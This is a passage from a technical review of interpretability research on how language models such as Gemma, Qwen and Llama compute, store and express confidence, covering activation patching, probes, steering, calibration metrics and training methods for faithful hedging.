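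Swapping newline activations between questions suggests that the newline carries the model's confidence as well as the content of the answer, such as the year 1998. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered the confidence rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised the rating of the low-confidence question. The shift was largest at layer 26. Swaps between questions with similar ratings had no such directional effect. If the newline carried only content, activations from any other question should have been about equally disruptive.

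### Tracing the route to the rating

These four experiments show where a confidence signal is, but not how it gets to the colon. To trace its path, the researchers blocked attention between chosen tokens across 12 layers at a time. They used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, and measured how often the rating changed over 500 questions:

| Blocked connection | Ratings changed, at most | Layers with the largest effect |
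|---|---|---|
| Final colon to newline | about 21% | 30–36 |
| Final colon to question and answer | about 10% | – |
| Final colon to the token after the newline (control) | about 10% | – |
| Newline to answer | about 20% | 22–28 |

Cutting the colon off from the question and answer had no more effect than the control, which is strong evidence that the model does not work out its confidence from scratch at the colon. The other results suggest that information passes from the answer to the newline and then to the colon. But the control changed a tenth of the ratings, so the direct link from newline to colon accounts for only about 11 percentage points of the change, and most ratings stayed the same without it.

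Other routes also exist. The original prompt has more than a hundred tokens of instructions between the newline and the colon, and blocking the link between those two tokens had no effect. The signal may reach the colon through the instructions, because blocking every later token from attending to the newline changed 20% of ratings. When the researchers blocked all later tokens from attending to the answer, 70% of ratings changed. Letting only the newline attend to the answer reduced this to 40%. The newline can therefore pass on much of the information the model needs for its rating, but not all of it.

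The main pattern also held for ratings from 0 to 100, for mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in the smaller Qwen2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, restoring and swapping activations at the newline had the expected effects, but averaging them out made no difference. The researchers attribute the lack of effect to copies of the signal in the model's written reasoning, especially near its end.

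In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied the last stage of the process in two models with 3 billion parameters. They found a small set of components, mostly in the middle and late layers, that raises stated confidence in wrong answers by acting at the final token of the prompt. This fits with the late effects at Gemma's colon. Their tests of individual components changed activations only at that token, so the tests don't show whether these models also store an assessment earlier.

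### More than token probabilities

To find out what the stored signal represents, the DeepMind team tried to predict stated confidence from six summaries of the answer's token log-probabilities: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. Together they explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. The activations at the newline explained a further 38% at layer 40, so the rating is not just a readout of these six summaries.

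The 38% is not a precise measure of how much the model uses. Another regression in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, which set the penalty on large weights differently, recovered about 75% of the variance from the newline. Probes could also read confidence from the token after the newline, even though none of the interventions there affected the rating.

The researchers interpret their results using two accounts of confidence from neuroscience. In a first-order account, the same signal determines both a choice and the confidence in it. A first-order model would answer 1998 because that year had the highest probability, and base its rating on that probability. In a second-order account, a partly separate process evaluates the choice after it is made. People do something similar when they can't recall a name but recognise that a suggested one is wrong.

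The team favours the second-order account, partly because token probabilities explain so little of the rating. They also steered, restored and averaged out activations at the token just before the answer, where the network determines the answer's first token. Under a first-order account, these interventions should have affected the rating, but none did.

This counts against the simplest first-order account, in which the model takes its rating directly from the token probabilities of its answer. A broader first-order account is still possible, in which the rating reflects how strongly the model favours 1998 over other years. Token probabilities may be a poor measure of that preference because they also depend on phrasing, so the rating could follow the preference closely and still correlate weakly with token probabilities. Comparing the rating with sampling consistency or semantic entropy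 would help to settle this, but the researchers didn't do so.

Even if a separate evaluation exists, it can be biased. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in answers presented as their own. The bias was largest for some wrong answers, which models gave a confidence near zero when they were presented as the user's but up to 60% when they were presented as the model's.

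### Before the request, and after the answer

The DeepMind team's experiments show that Gemma had assessed its answer before it reached the request for a rating. The team draws a slightly stronger conclusion, that the model assesses an answer automatically while generating it, but they did not observe the assessment when Gemma first wrote the answers. Gemma had written them in an earlier run, with a prompt that put the confidence instructions first. The team studied activations from a second run, in which the model processed the finished answer in a new prompt.

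A larger limitation is that the answers contained no hedges, so the researchers didn't test whether the stored assessment influences a model's use of words like "probably".

A hedge can draw on the confidence assessment that a model stores after its answer only if the hedge comes later still. The hedge in "BSkyB probably launched its digital service in 1998" comes before the year, so it can't use that assessment, but a hedge at the end, as in "1998, I think", could. Some information about confidence is available earlier, but it seems to be weaker. A probe could explain only about 20% of the variance in Gemma's later ratings from the token just before the answer, compared with about 75% at the newline. Some features inside a small Qwen model push it towards "might", but nobody has connected them to this stored signal.

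### Using confidence to decide whether to answer

A confidence signal could affect a model's behaviour as well as its ratings. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions with four options, then received the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The second prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

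GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question. The best predictor of abstention was the probability it had given its original answer, after recalibration, which did much better than the question's difficulty or its topic and wording. At a confidence of about 77%, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer.

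The models also adjusted to explicit instructions, though not exactly. When the researchers told GPT-4o to abstain if its confidence was below a threshold, it abstained more often as they raised the threshold. But it was too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46%.

The researchers steered Gemma's activations between low and high confidence. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Some of this very large effect comes from how they made the steering direction. They chose high- and low-confidence examples by ranking questions on the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the direction should change abstention even if it represents little else.

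Stated confidence and the recalibrated token probabilities correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. In all four models, the two together predicted abstention better than either did alone, even though stated confidence was worse than the token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran and colleagues say these results are consistent with a second-order account but don't establish one.

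### Catching and correcting errors

Error detection offers another test of the two accounts. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and rate its confidence. They then showed Gemma each of its answers, asked whether the answer was correct, and asked for a second one. Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers and rejected 32% of its wrong ones. Its second answers raised accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%.

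Among Gemma's wrong answers, token probabilities did not predict which ones it would catch (AUROC 0.48). Stated confidence was a better predictor (0.74), and a probe on the activations at the newline was better still (0.89 or 0.96, depending on the analysis), even though the request to check the answer came after the newline. The probe also had some success at predicting which errors Gemma would correct when it changed its answer (0.61), while stated confidence was close to chance (0.52).

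Token probabilities did not predict which errors Gemma caught, which is evidence for a separate evaluation. Kumaran and colleagues also argue that a first-order system could never detect its own errors, because Gemma always picked the most probable next token and a first-order signal must therefore favour the answer it gave. This argument is weaker, because it works when there are only two options but not for open questions. A model might give 1998 a probability of 0.3 and spread the rest over a dozen other years. Its best guess, 1998, would then be more likely wrong than right, and a first-order system could report that.

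Restoring activations had a larger effect here than on ratings. Hiding the answer removed nearly all of Gemma's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and restoring the newline at layer 30 brought back about 74% of it. But averaging out the newline alone had no effect, because the last token of the answer carries the same information. Averaging out both reduced performance in the middle layers more than averaging out only the answer's last token. The newline is therefore one of at least two places that hold the assessment, and it is easier to study because it is not part of the answer.

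### Standing by an answer or being right

If stated confidence estimates the chance that an answer is right, it should be good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared this with how well it predicts whether a model will stand by its answer. Eight models, four of them reasoning models, answered questions and rated their confidence. In a separate step, they saw their answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or replace it with "I don't know". The main measure is the difference between two AUROCs:

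$$\Delta=\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}}-\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

This gap averaged +0.16 for stated confidence over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, but was close to zero for confidence based on token probabilities. The gap for stated confidence was about as large in reasoning models as in the others, and it remained when the prompt no longer urged caution.

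A positive gap doesn't on its own show that stated confidence measures anything besides the chance of being right. Suppose a model rates half its answers at 90% and half at 60%, both ratings are perfectly calibrated, and it abstains whenever its confidence is below 75%. Its ratings predict abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But they separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.70, because some of the 90% answers are wrong and many of the 60% answers are right. The gap between the two AUROCs is 0.30, even with perfect calibration.

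Kumaran addresses this problem by removing the part of stated confidence that token probabilities can predict. In the four models without reasoning, what remained still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would be noise and would predict neither.

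That doesn't follow if the model uses the same noisy estimate to decide whether to answer or abstain. When a model overrates an answer, it will state higher confidence and be more likely to stand by the answer, though the answer is no more likely to be right. The remainder would then predict abstention but not correctness, as in the experiment. The result therefore doesn't show whether the cause is a separate readiness to commit or a mistaken belief about being right. In either case, part of what raises a model's stated confidence also makes it stand by its answer without making the answer more likely to be right.

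The activations show a similar imbalance. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe at the token right after the answer, before the model had processed any mention of abstaining, had an AUROC of 0.94 for predicting whether the model would later abstain. A probe for correctness at the same token had an AUROC of about 0.66. The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular. Another study similarly found separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence.

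Kumaran also steered Gemma 4 along the part of the stated-confidence direction that is orthogonal to the token-probability direction. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering. The same test was not practical in Gemma 3 because the two directions were too similar to separate.

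## Why the internal signal is lost on the way to the report

A model's stated confidence is often a poor guide to whether its answer is right, even when a probe can predict correctness from the model's activations. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar call this a readout failure. On their account, the model has usable information about its own accuracy but doesn't draw on it when it produces a confidence score.

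A model's confidence ratings can be inaccurate but still show which answers are more likely to be right. If the ratings are all 40 points too high but rank the answers correctly, subtracting 40 corrects them. But if the model states 90% every time, no adjustment to the ratings can recover the ranking. AUROC can distinguish these cases because it measures ranking, but ECE can't.

The two main tests of this hypothesis are Miao and Ungar's study and *Wired for Overconfidence*, by Zhao and colleagues. Both concern the confidence numbers that small open models give when asked, so neither study shows what happens to hedging words.

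### An accuracy signal before the answer

Miao and Ungar studied Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B with three prompts:

- solve the problem, with no mention of confidence
- rate from 0 to 100 how confident you are that you can solve the problem, without solving it
- give the rating first, then solve the problem

The model attempted each question 50 times, and its accuracy on a question was the share of attempts it got right. The researchers trained a linear probe to predict this accuracy from the activations at the last token of the solve-only prompt, before the model had written anything. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's output correlated with accuracy at 0.80. On held-out questions, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy, and a second probe, trained on the rating-only prompt to predict stated confidence, explained up to 85% of the variance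 in the ratings.

The accuracy probe may have learned which questions are hard for any model. In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), which tested six models on word recall, the average failure rate of the other five models predicted a model's failures better than any probe on that model's activations. Knowing that a question is hard would still help a model rate its own answers, but it isn't the same as detecting its own uncertainty.

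Miao and Ungar next compared the weight vectors of the two probes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity stayed below 0.04 at every layer. They conclude that the model probably represents how likely it is to be right separately from the confidence it will express.

Miao and Ungar computed a confidence direction and an accuracy direction by subtracting average activations, high-confidence minus low-confidence and high-accuracy minus low-accuracy. The cosine between the two directions was up to +0.26 with a prompt for a rating alone, but as low as −0.63 with a prompt for both a rating and a solution. They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that signs of effort on a hard problem raise the rating instead of lowering it.

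The name is stronger than the experiment supports. The combined prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and the activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. At most, the result shows that an upcoming task changes how the two directions relate. The two extreme values also come from different layers, 21 and 15.

### What perpendicular directions prove

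Two probes can have perpendicular weight vectors and still give strongly correlated readings. Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The accuracy probe reads the first number, so its weight vector is (1, 0), and the confidence probe reads the second, so its weight vector is (0, 1). Their cosine is exactly 0. Now suppose four questions produce these activations:

| Question | Activation | Accuracy reading | Confidence reading |
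|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 3) | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | (3, 2) | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |

The readings correlate at 0.8, because the two numbers tend to rise together. In general, for weight vectors $w_A$ and $w_B$ and activations with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the correlation between the readings is

$$\rho=\frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

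The cosine is the same formula without $\Sigma$. The two are guaranteed to agree only if activations vary equally in every direction, but real activations vary mostly along a few directions.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) used the similarity between probes' weight vectors to predict how well a truthfulness probe trained on one kind of data would work on another. Similarity computed with the covariance matrix explained 98% of the variation in performance, while plain cosine similarity explained 56%, and as little as 1% in some conditions. Activations hardly vary in thousands of dimensions, and these dimensions add noise to the weight vectors that can hide a real similarity.

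A probe's weights may not resemble the difference it detects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained 150 probes on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether the model would succeed at a task. It compared each probe's weight vector with the activation pattern associated with the probe's output, which was almost identical to the difference between the average activations for successes and failures. The median cosine similarity was only 0.23 for Qwen and 0.30 for Llama. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the weight vectors for six properties related to self-monitoring were nearly perpendicular to one another, yet a single component accounted for 68% to 97% of the variance in the corresponding average differences.

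Miao and Ungar anticipated part of this problem and ran four further analyses, using sets of up to ten directions for each property. Two of these analyses don't answer the objection. In one, they found that the angles between the sets were about as wide as between random sets, but angles ignore the covariance just as the cosine does. In the other, they removed all ten accuracy directions from the activations, and a confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power. But in the example above, deleting the first number would also leave the confidence probe with all of its power, even though the readings correlate at 0.8.

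The other two analyses are relevant to it because they compare readings. The strongest correlation between any combination of accuracy readings and any combination of confidence readings was 0.40, and in most layers it was between 0.23 and 0.36. When the researchers predicted each property using only the other's directions, they explained at most 5.6% of its variance, compared with 64% in the two-number example.

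So the two signals seem largely separate in this model, though the near-zero cosine could not have shown it. The overlap may be somewhat larger than these analyses suggest, because the accuracy directions alone accounted for only 17% to 28% of the variance in accuracy, compared with up to 55% for the original probe.

Separate signals could also arise because the model never learned a readout, rather than because a readout failed. As *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out, a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. The probe learned from many graded answers which activation patterns go with success, but the model may never have learned to connect those patterns with a number from 0 to 100.

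### Steering the number to match the probe

To control the confidence a model states, Miao and Ungar used 11 versions of the rating-only prompt. Ten included a note, such as a warning that the model is extremely uncertain of its mathematical abilities. For each question, they took the model's average activations for ratings above 75% and subtracted its average activations for ratings below 25%. They then averaged these differences over questions to get a single vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding this vector raised the average rating on math problems from 45% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the rating to 18%.

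Comparing ratings of the same question keeps difficulty out of the vector, so the vector largely reflects the effect of the notes rather than how the model's confidence differs between easy and hard questions. Like the direction that makes a model hedge more, the vector can be used to control the wording, but it doesn't link that wording to anything the model has assessed.

Their correction supplies that link in two steps. First, the accuracy probe estimates the chance of a right answer, and a curve fitted on separate questions recalibrates the estimate. The researchers then look up how strongly to steer. If the probe's estimate is 30%, and a strength of −0.4 produces an average rating of 30% on the validation questions, they steer by −0.4. These are the results on mathematics problems:

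| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 4.0-fold |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 10.6-fold |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 3.4-fold |

The paper describes this as a 4- to 7-fold improvement, but its figures range from 3.4 to 10.6. It doesn't report AUROC, so a low ECE could in principle come from ratings that hardly vary between questions.

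The paper's other figures allow a rough comparison between steering and subtracting each model's average overconfidence from all its token probabilities, which were 68 to 75 points too high on average. The paper reports the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy on each question, which equals the square of the average gap plus the variance of the gaps. Subtracting the average gap would leave only the variance, about 0.037 for Llama, 0.035 for Mistral and 0.02 for Qwen. Steering left average squared gaps of 0.024, 0.021 and 0.035, so it did better than subtraction in Llama and Mistral but worse in Qwen.

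As in Ji and colleagues' steering of hedges, the researchers, not the model, connect the internal signal to the report. A program that printed the probe's estimate would therefore be just as useful to users.

### Components that raise confidence in wrong answers

Zhao and colleagues looked for the part of the network that makes ratings too high. They had instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B answer a question and then rate their answer from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, they replaced it with the true one, left the rest of the prompt alone, and checked how this affected the rating. For example, when a model gave Henry Feilden's occupation as "architect", they changed its answer to "politician".

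They measured the model's leaning towards high ratings by comparing logits. With $H$ a set of high numbers from 70 to 99, $L$ a set of low numbers from 0 to 30, and $z_c$ the logit of the first token of number $c$, the leaning is

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{c\in H}z_c-\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{c\in L}z_c$$

The main analysis used only the wrong answers for which inserting the truth sharply reduced this leaning, and estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to the difference. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, out of more than 500,000, eliminated 74% to 79% of the leaning on two sets of factual questions. The most important components were largely the same across question sets.

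This might suggest that the components respond to falsehood, but a control experiment on Qwen rules that out:

| Replacement for the model's answer | Example | Change in leaning | Top ten components shared with main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | politician | −8.50 | 10 |
| True answer, reworded | political leader | −8.24 | 9 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 | 10 |
| Unrelated phrase | board game | −8.68 | 7 |

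Replacing a wrong answer with another wrong one lowered confidence almost as much as replacing it with the correct answer. Confidence fell mainly because the answer was no longer the one the model had chosen. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues likewise found that models are more confident in answers presented as their own.

In other cases, inserting the true answer raised the model's confidence. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis on those cases, they found a different set of components that included none of the original top ten. The quality of an answer may therefore affect the rating through a separate route. The components in the main analysis explain one source of inflated confidence, but not how the model arrives at its ratings in general.

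### Testing a near-perfect calibration score

Zhao and colleagues then intervened on the top ten components for all questions, whether the answers were right or wrong. One method replaced each component's output with its average output on prompts with the true answer inserted. The other subtracted $\alpha$ times the average difference between the component's outputs on the original and altered prompts. On PopQA, subtraction lowered Qwen's ECE from 0.492 to 0.111, and averaging lowered Llama's from 0.570 to 0.018.

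A model could also get an almost perfect ECE of 0.018 by giving every answer the same rating, equal to its accuracy. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that this uninformative strategy can get a lower calibration error than reporting the true probabilities.

The Brier score helps to detect it. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ in each answer and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

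$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and ratings that separate right answers from wrong ones improve the score. If a model has accuracy $a$ and always states the same confidence $c$, then

$$\mathrm{Brier}=a(1-a)+(c-a)^2,\qquad \mathrm{ECE}=|c-a|$$

A model that is right 20% of the time and always states 20% has a Brier score of 0.16. After the intervention that brought Llama's ECE to 0.018, its Brier score was 0.161.

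The results at other strengths make the resemblance look less like a coincidence. For a model that always gives the same rating, subtracting the square of the ECE from the Brier score leaves $a(1-a)$. The interventions didn't change Llama's answers, so $a$ is the same in every row:

| Intervention on Llama | ECE | Brier score | Brier − ECE² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.570 | 0.495 | 0.170 |
| Subtraction, α = 0.4 | 0.196 | 0.189 | 0.151 |
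| Subtraction, α = 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 | 0.142 |
| Subtraction, α = 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 | 0.161 |
| Subtraction, α = 0.8 | 0.031 | 0.163 | 0.162 |
| Averaging | 0.018 | 0.161 | 0.161 |

The last three rows are all consistent with a model that is right about 20% of the time and gives nearly every answer the same rating. Between α = 0.5 and α = 0.6, the ECE improved but the Brier score got worse, most likely because the stronger push removed differences between ratings that had helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. So the most useful ratings in the table are probably those at α = 0.5, even though their ECE isn't the lowest.

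This evidence is strong but circumstantial. If Llama's accuracy was 23%, a constant rating would have a Brier score of 0.177, so a score of 0.161 would mean some information remained. An AUROC would show whether it did, but Zhao and colleagues don't report one.

Qwen's improvement is harder to dismiss, because its ratings still carried some information after the best intervention. Its average rating before the intervention was 66%, so if it was overconfident at every level, an ECE of 0.492 implies an accuracy of about 17%. A constant rating of 17% would have a Brier score of 0.14, and Qwen's score after the best intervention was lower, at 0.130. In the larger Qwen2.5 7B, subtraction reduced the ECE on PopQA from 0.647 to 0.068, but the same check isn't possible without a Brier score.

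Zhao and colleagues also achieved a low ECE without changing the network. They used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to a model's ratings using answers already marked right or wrong. It brought Llama's ECE on PopQA to 0.008 and beat the best subtraction result in all four comparisons. A rising curve keeps the ratings in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change.

### Reconciling a failed readout with a stored assessment

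Gemma 3 27B's ratings draw on an assessment stored after the answer. Their AUROC was 0.71, so some information about accuracy reached them.

Zhao and colleagues' results are compatible with this. A rating could combine a real evaluation with a bias towards high numbers. A strong bias would squeeze the ratings together near the top of the scale, and partly removing it would spread them out again. This may be why Llama's ratings seem to have been most informative at moderate strengths. Zhao and colleagues' control experiment also fits Kumaran's finding that stated confidence predicts whether a model will keep an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

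Miao and Ungar's results are harder to reconcile with Gemma's, but they asked for the rating before the model had produced an answer to evaluate. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compared ratings before and after answering in GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five instruction-tuned open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Ratings after the answer were usually better. On mathematics, the average AUROC of the two closed models rose from 0.61 to 0.77 and their ECE fell from 0.29 to 0.21, so working through a problem doesn't generally make a model's rating worse. In the open models, however, AUROC rose only from 0.59 to 0.62, so timing can't be the whole explanation for them.

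Nor does size account for the difference. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) tested instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 models of three sizes:

| Parameters | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, repeated answers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.584 | 0.838 |
| 70 billion | 0.367 | 0.835 |
| 405 billion | 0.487 | 0.819 |

Agreement among repeated answers separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well at every model size, but the two larger models' stated confidence did no better than guessing. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.367, which means it tended to rate wrong answers higher than right ones. In this family, the models' repeated answers provided good information about accuracy that was missing from their ratings.

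Training may matter more. Miao and Ungar analyzed directions in a base model, which had not been trained to follow an instruction to rate itself. Tao and colleagues found that tuning raised the AUROC of stated confidence in all six Qwen3 pairs, so the separation between the two directions might be smaller in tuned models. Comparing the directions before and after tuning, with ratings taken both before and after the answer, would test this directly, but nobody has done so.

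Tuned models still leave some information unused. Kale trained probes to predict correctness in the five open models and compared the best ones with the models' own ratings:

| Questions | AUROC gain before answering | AUROC gain after answering | ECE change after answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | +0.11 | +0.10 | −0.17 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | +0.07 | −0.06 |
| Logic | +0.09 | +0.15 | −0.18 |

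The AUROC gains are a better estimate than the ECE gains of how much information the ratings leave out. The probes learned the right overall level of confidence from about a thousand graded answers per type of question, and Platt scaling could have produced much of the same ECE improvement without finding any new information.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) studied reasoning models and also found that probes lead on both measures. A probe trained only on TriviaQA stayed well calibrated on a second set of factual questions, where the ECE of the stated scores more than doubled. The probe did less well on the harder SimpleQA, so its advantage depends partly on how similar new questions are to its training questions.

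A model's stated confidence may reflect some kinds of error but not others. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found that probes could detect when a model was working from corrupted input, while its stated confidence mostly reflected whether the final output looked plausible. Such a rating would be low for an absurd answer but high for a plausible one that came from a faulty step.

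## Training models to hedge faithfully

A model's hedges and confidence ratings leave out some of the information in its activations, and training might teach it to use more of that information. Researchers first have to decide whether the hedges should match how often the model is right, how strongly it favours its answer, or what a reader should believe.

Suppose a model gives 1999 as the year BSkyB launched its digital service in 19 of 20 samples. When it is this consistent on questions of this kind, it is right only 60% of the time. It also adds a fluent explanation, which makes readers 10 points more confident than the hedge alone would. The three targets then call for different words:

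| Target | What the hedge should convey | Suitable wording | What the training needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal confidence | 95% | "Almost certainly 1999" | Repeated answers |
| Accuracy | 60% | "More likely than not, it was 1999" | Graded answers |
| Reader's belief | 50%, so that the reader ends up at 60% | "The odds are about even that it was 1999" | Graded answers and readers, real or simulated |

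Training a model to match its hedging to its accuracy makes it sound less certain of errors it keeps repeating. But the hedges may then reflect an error rate learned from graders rather than any doubt about the answer.

Earlier work trained models to hedge in ways that matched their accuracy or helped the reader. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) call a model linguistically calibrated if its text lets readers make calibrated forecasts. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to include statements of confidence, such as "I am certain that", in long answers. They then used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a reward. The reward was higher when a reader of the text could give calibrated answers to related questions. The trained model was significantly better calibrated in both automated and human tests.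 In *LACIE* (2024), Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal also fine-tuned models to take a listener into account.

### Adding hedges to a model's own answers

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), the method in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, aims at internal confidence. It builds its training data from the model's own answers:

1. The model answers each of 5,654 PopQA questions ten times.
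2. For each answer, a small language model checks how many of the other nine contradict it.
3. A table turns the share that don't contradict it into a phrase. The phrases run from "impossible" (10% or less) through "possible" (40–55%) and "likely" (55–70%) to "certain" (over 90%).
4. Another model works the phrase into the sentence, or a template adds it at the end, as in "It is likely."
5. The researchers fine-tune the model on all the hedged answers.

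Suppose seven of the ten answers name Woody Allen as a film's director and the other three each name a different person. Each Woody Allen answer agrees with six of the other nine, or 67%, so it gets the hedge "likely". Each of the other three agrees with none and gets "impossible". All ten answers go into the training data, so the model should still name Woody Allen about 70% of the time and change only its hedging.

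These are the faithfulness scores (cMFG) on PopQA for three instruction-tuned models:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to hedge | FUT, hedge in the sentence | FUT, hedge at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

OLMo 2 13B's gains carried over to two other sets of factual questions, where the model scored 0.76 and 0.77 with the hedge in the sentence. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points compared with the ordinary prompt. The mix of answers stayed close to the original, as intended.

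Hedging every answer at a medium level scores 0.75, and the best FUT models score only 0.04 higher. But these models use a wide range of hedges, so a better test is to compare their scores with what the same hedges would score if assigned to answers at random. The paper lists how often OLMo 2 13B used each phrase. If each phrase counts as the midpoint of its range, random assignment would score about 0.63. The model scored 0.78, so its hedges track its internal confidence on these questions.

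Many of the hedges are strange, however. More than half of this model's PopQA answers used "impossible" or "almost impossible". One sampled answer was "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." This tells a user who asked for the film's director only that it probably wasn't Michell, and "I don't know" would be clearer. The score rewards such a reply because an answer that hardly any other sample repeats has a confidence near zero.

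FUT also worked with a different list of phrases, such as "doubtful" and "good chance", and with a random mixture of the two lists. Both versions scored 0.80. This shows that a model can learn more than one set of phrases for expressing its confidence, but not that people would interpret them correctly, because the researchers updated the examples in the judge's instructions to match the new phrases. A version that predicted a number instead of writing a hedge scored 0.81, so using words lowered the score only slightly.

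Hedges inside the sentence did better than hedges at the end, though they often came before the answer, as in "It is very likely that Woody Allen directed". This is unexpected if models assess an answer mainly after writing it, as the experiments on Gemma's stated confidence suggest. The researchers attribute the result to hedges inside a sentence being more natural and so easier to learn. A model that has just written "almost impossible" may also pick an unusual name to fit, in which case the hedge would match the answer's consistency partly because it had influenced the answer.

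### Training on people's ratings of hedges

FUT relies on a fixed table of phrases. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) wanted a scale that covers whole sentences. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, they had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, write answers to 200 questions at five levels of confidence. They then paid online workers to rate 10,000 of the sentences from 0 to 100, with five ratings per sentence.

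They then trained a small model to predict the ratings. Its typical error was 7 points. GPT-5's was 17 with the decisiveness prompt from Yona and colleagues' 2024 study and 14 with a simpler prompt. The small model scored a whole set of answers in about a second, while GPT-5 took over ten minutes.

The comparison favours the small model. Tao and colleagues kept only ratings within one standard deviation of the average that reliable workers had given for that confidence level. This removed about three-quarters of the 50,000 ratings, including many that may have been honest disagreements. The small model was trained on ratings that had passed the same filter, while GPT-5 had no information about it.

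The researchers used this model to measure how well hedges match accuracy. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, telling Claude Sonnet 4 to hedge when uncertain raised the AUROC of its hedges from 0.62 to 0.82. The same instruction raised GPT-5's only from 0.50 to 0.53.

To make hedging the default, they fine-tuned Qwen3 8B. They first sampled ten answers to each of 200 SimpleQA questions and sorted the questions into five levels by the spread of the answers. They then paired each question with 40 sentences that stronger models had written at the matching level, from plain assertions to refusals. These are the results on other questions:

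| Version of Qwen3 8B | SimpleQA: ECE | SimpleQA: AUROC | NQ-Open: ECE | NQ-Open: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ordinary prompt | 0.778 | 0.479 | 0.440 | 0.501 |
| Original, told to hedge | 0.715 | 0.663 | 0.407 | 0.565 |
| Fine-tuned, ordinary prompt | 0.755 | 0.577 | 0.284 | 0.733 |

On SimpleQA, the source of the training questions, fine-tuning had a smaller effect than telling the model to hedge, but on NQ-Open, a set of real user queries, its effect was much larger. AUROC rose to 0.733. Using the same hedge everywhere would leave it at 0.5, so the rise shows that the hedges became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Some of that gain may come from refusals, which were among the training sentences and count as zero confidence in the AUROC.

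The training data also has a flaw, because the stronger models received the correct answer to each question and put it into every sentence except the refusals. For example, the listed answer to how old the pianist Ken Noda was when the Reagans invited him to perform at the White House is 20. If Qwen's ten answers ranged from 12 to 30, it would train on sentences such as "I think Ken Noda was around 20". The hedge would reflect Qwen's uncertainty, but Qwen may never have given that answer. FUT avoids this problem because it adds hedges only to the model's own answers.

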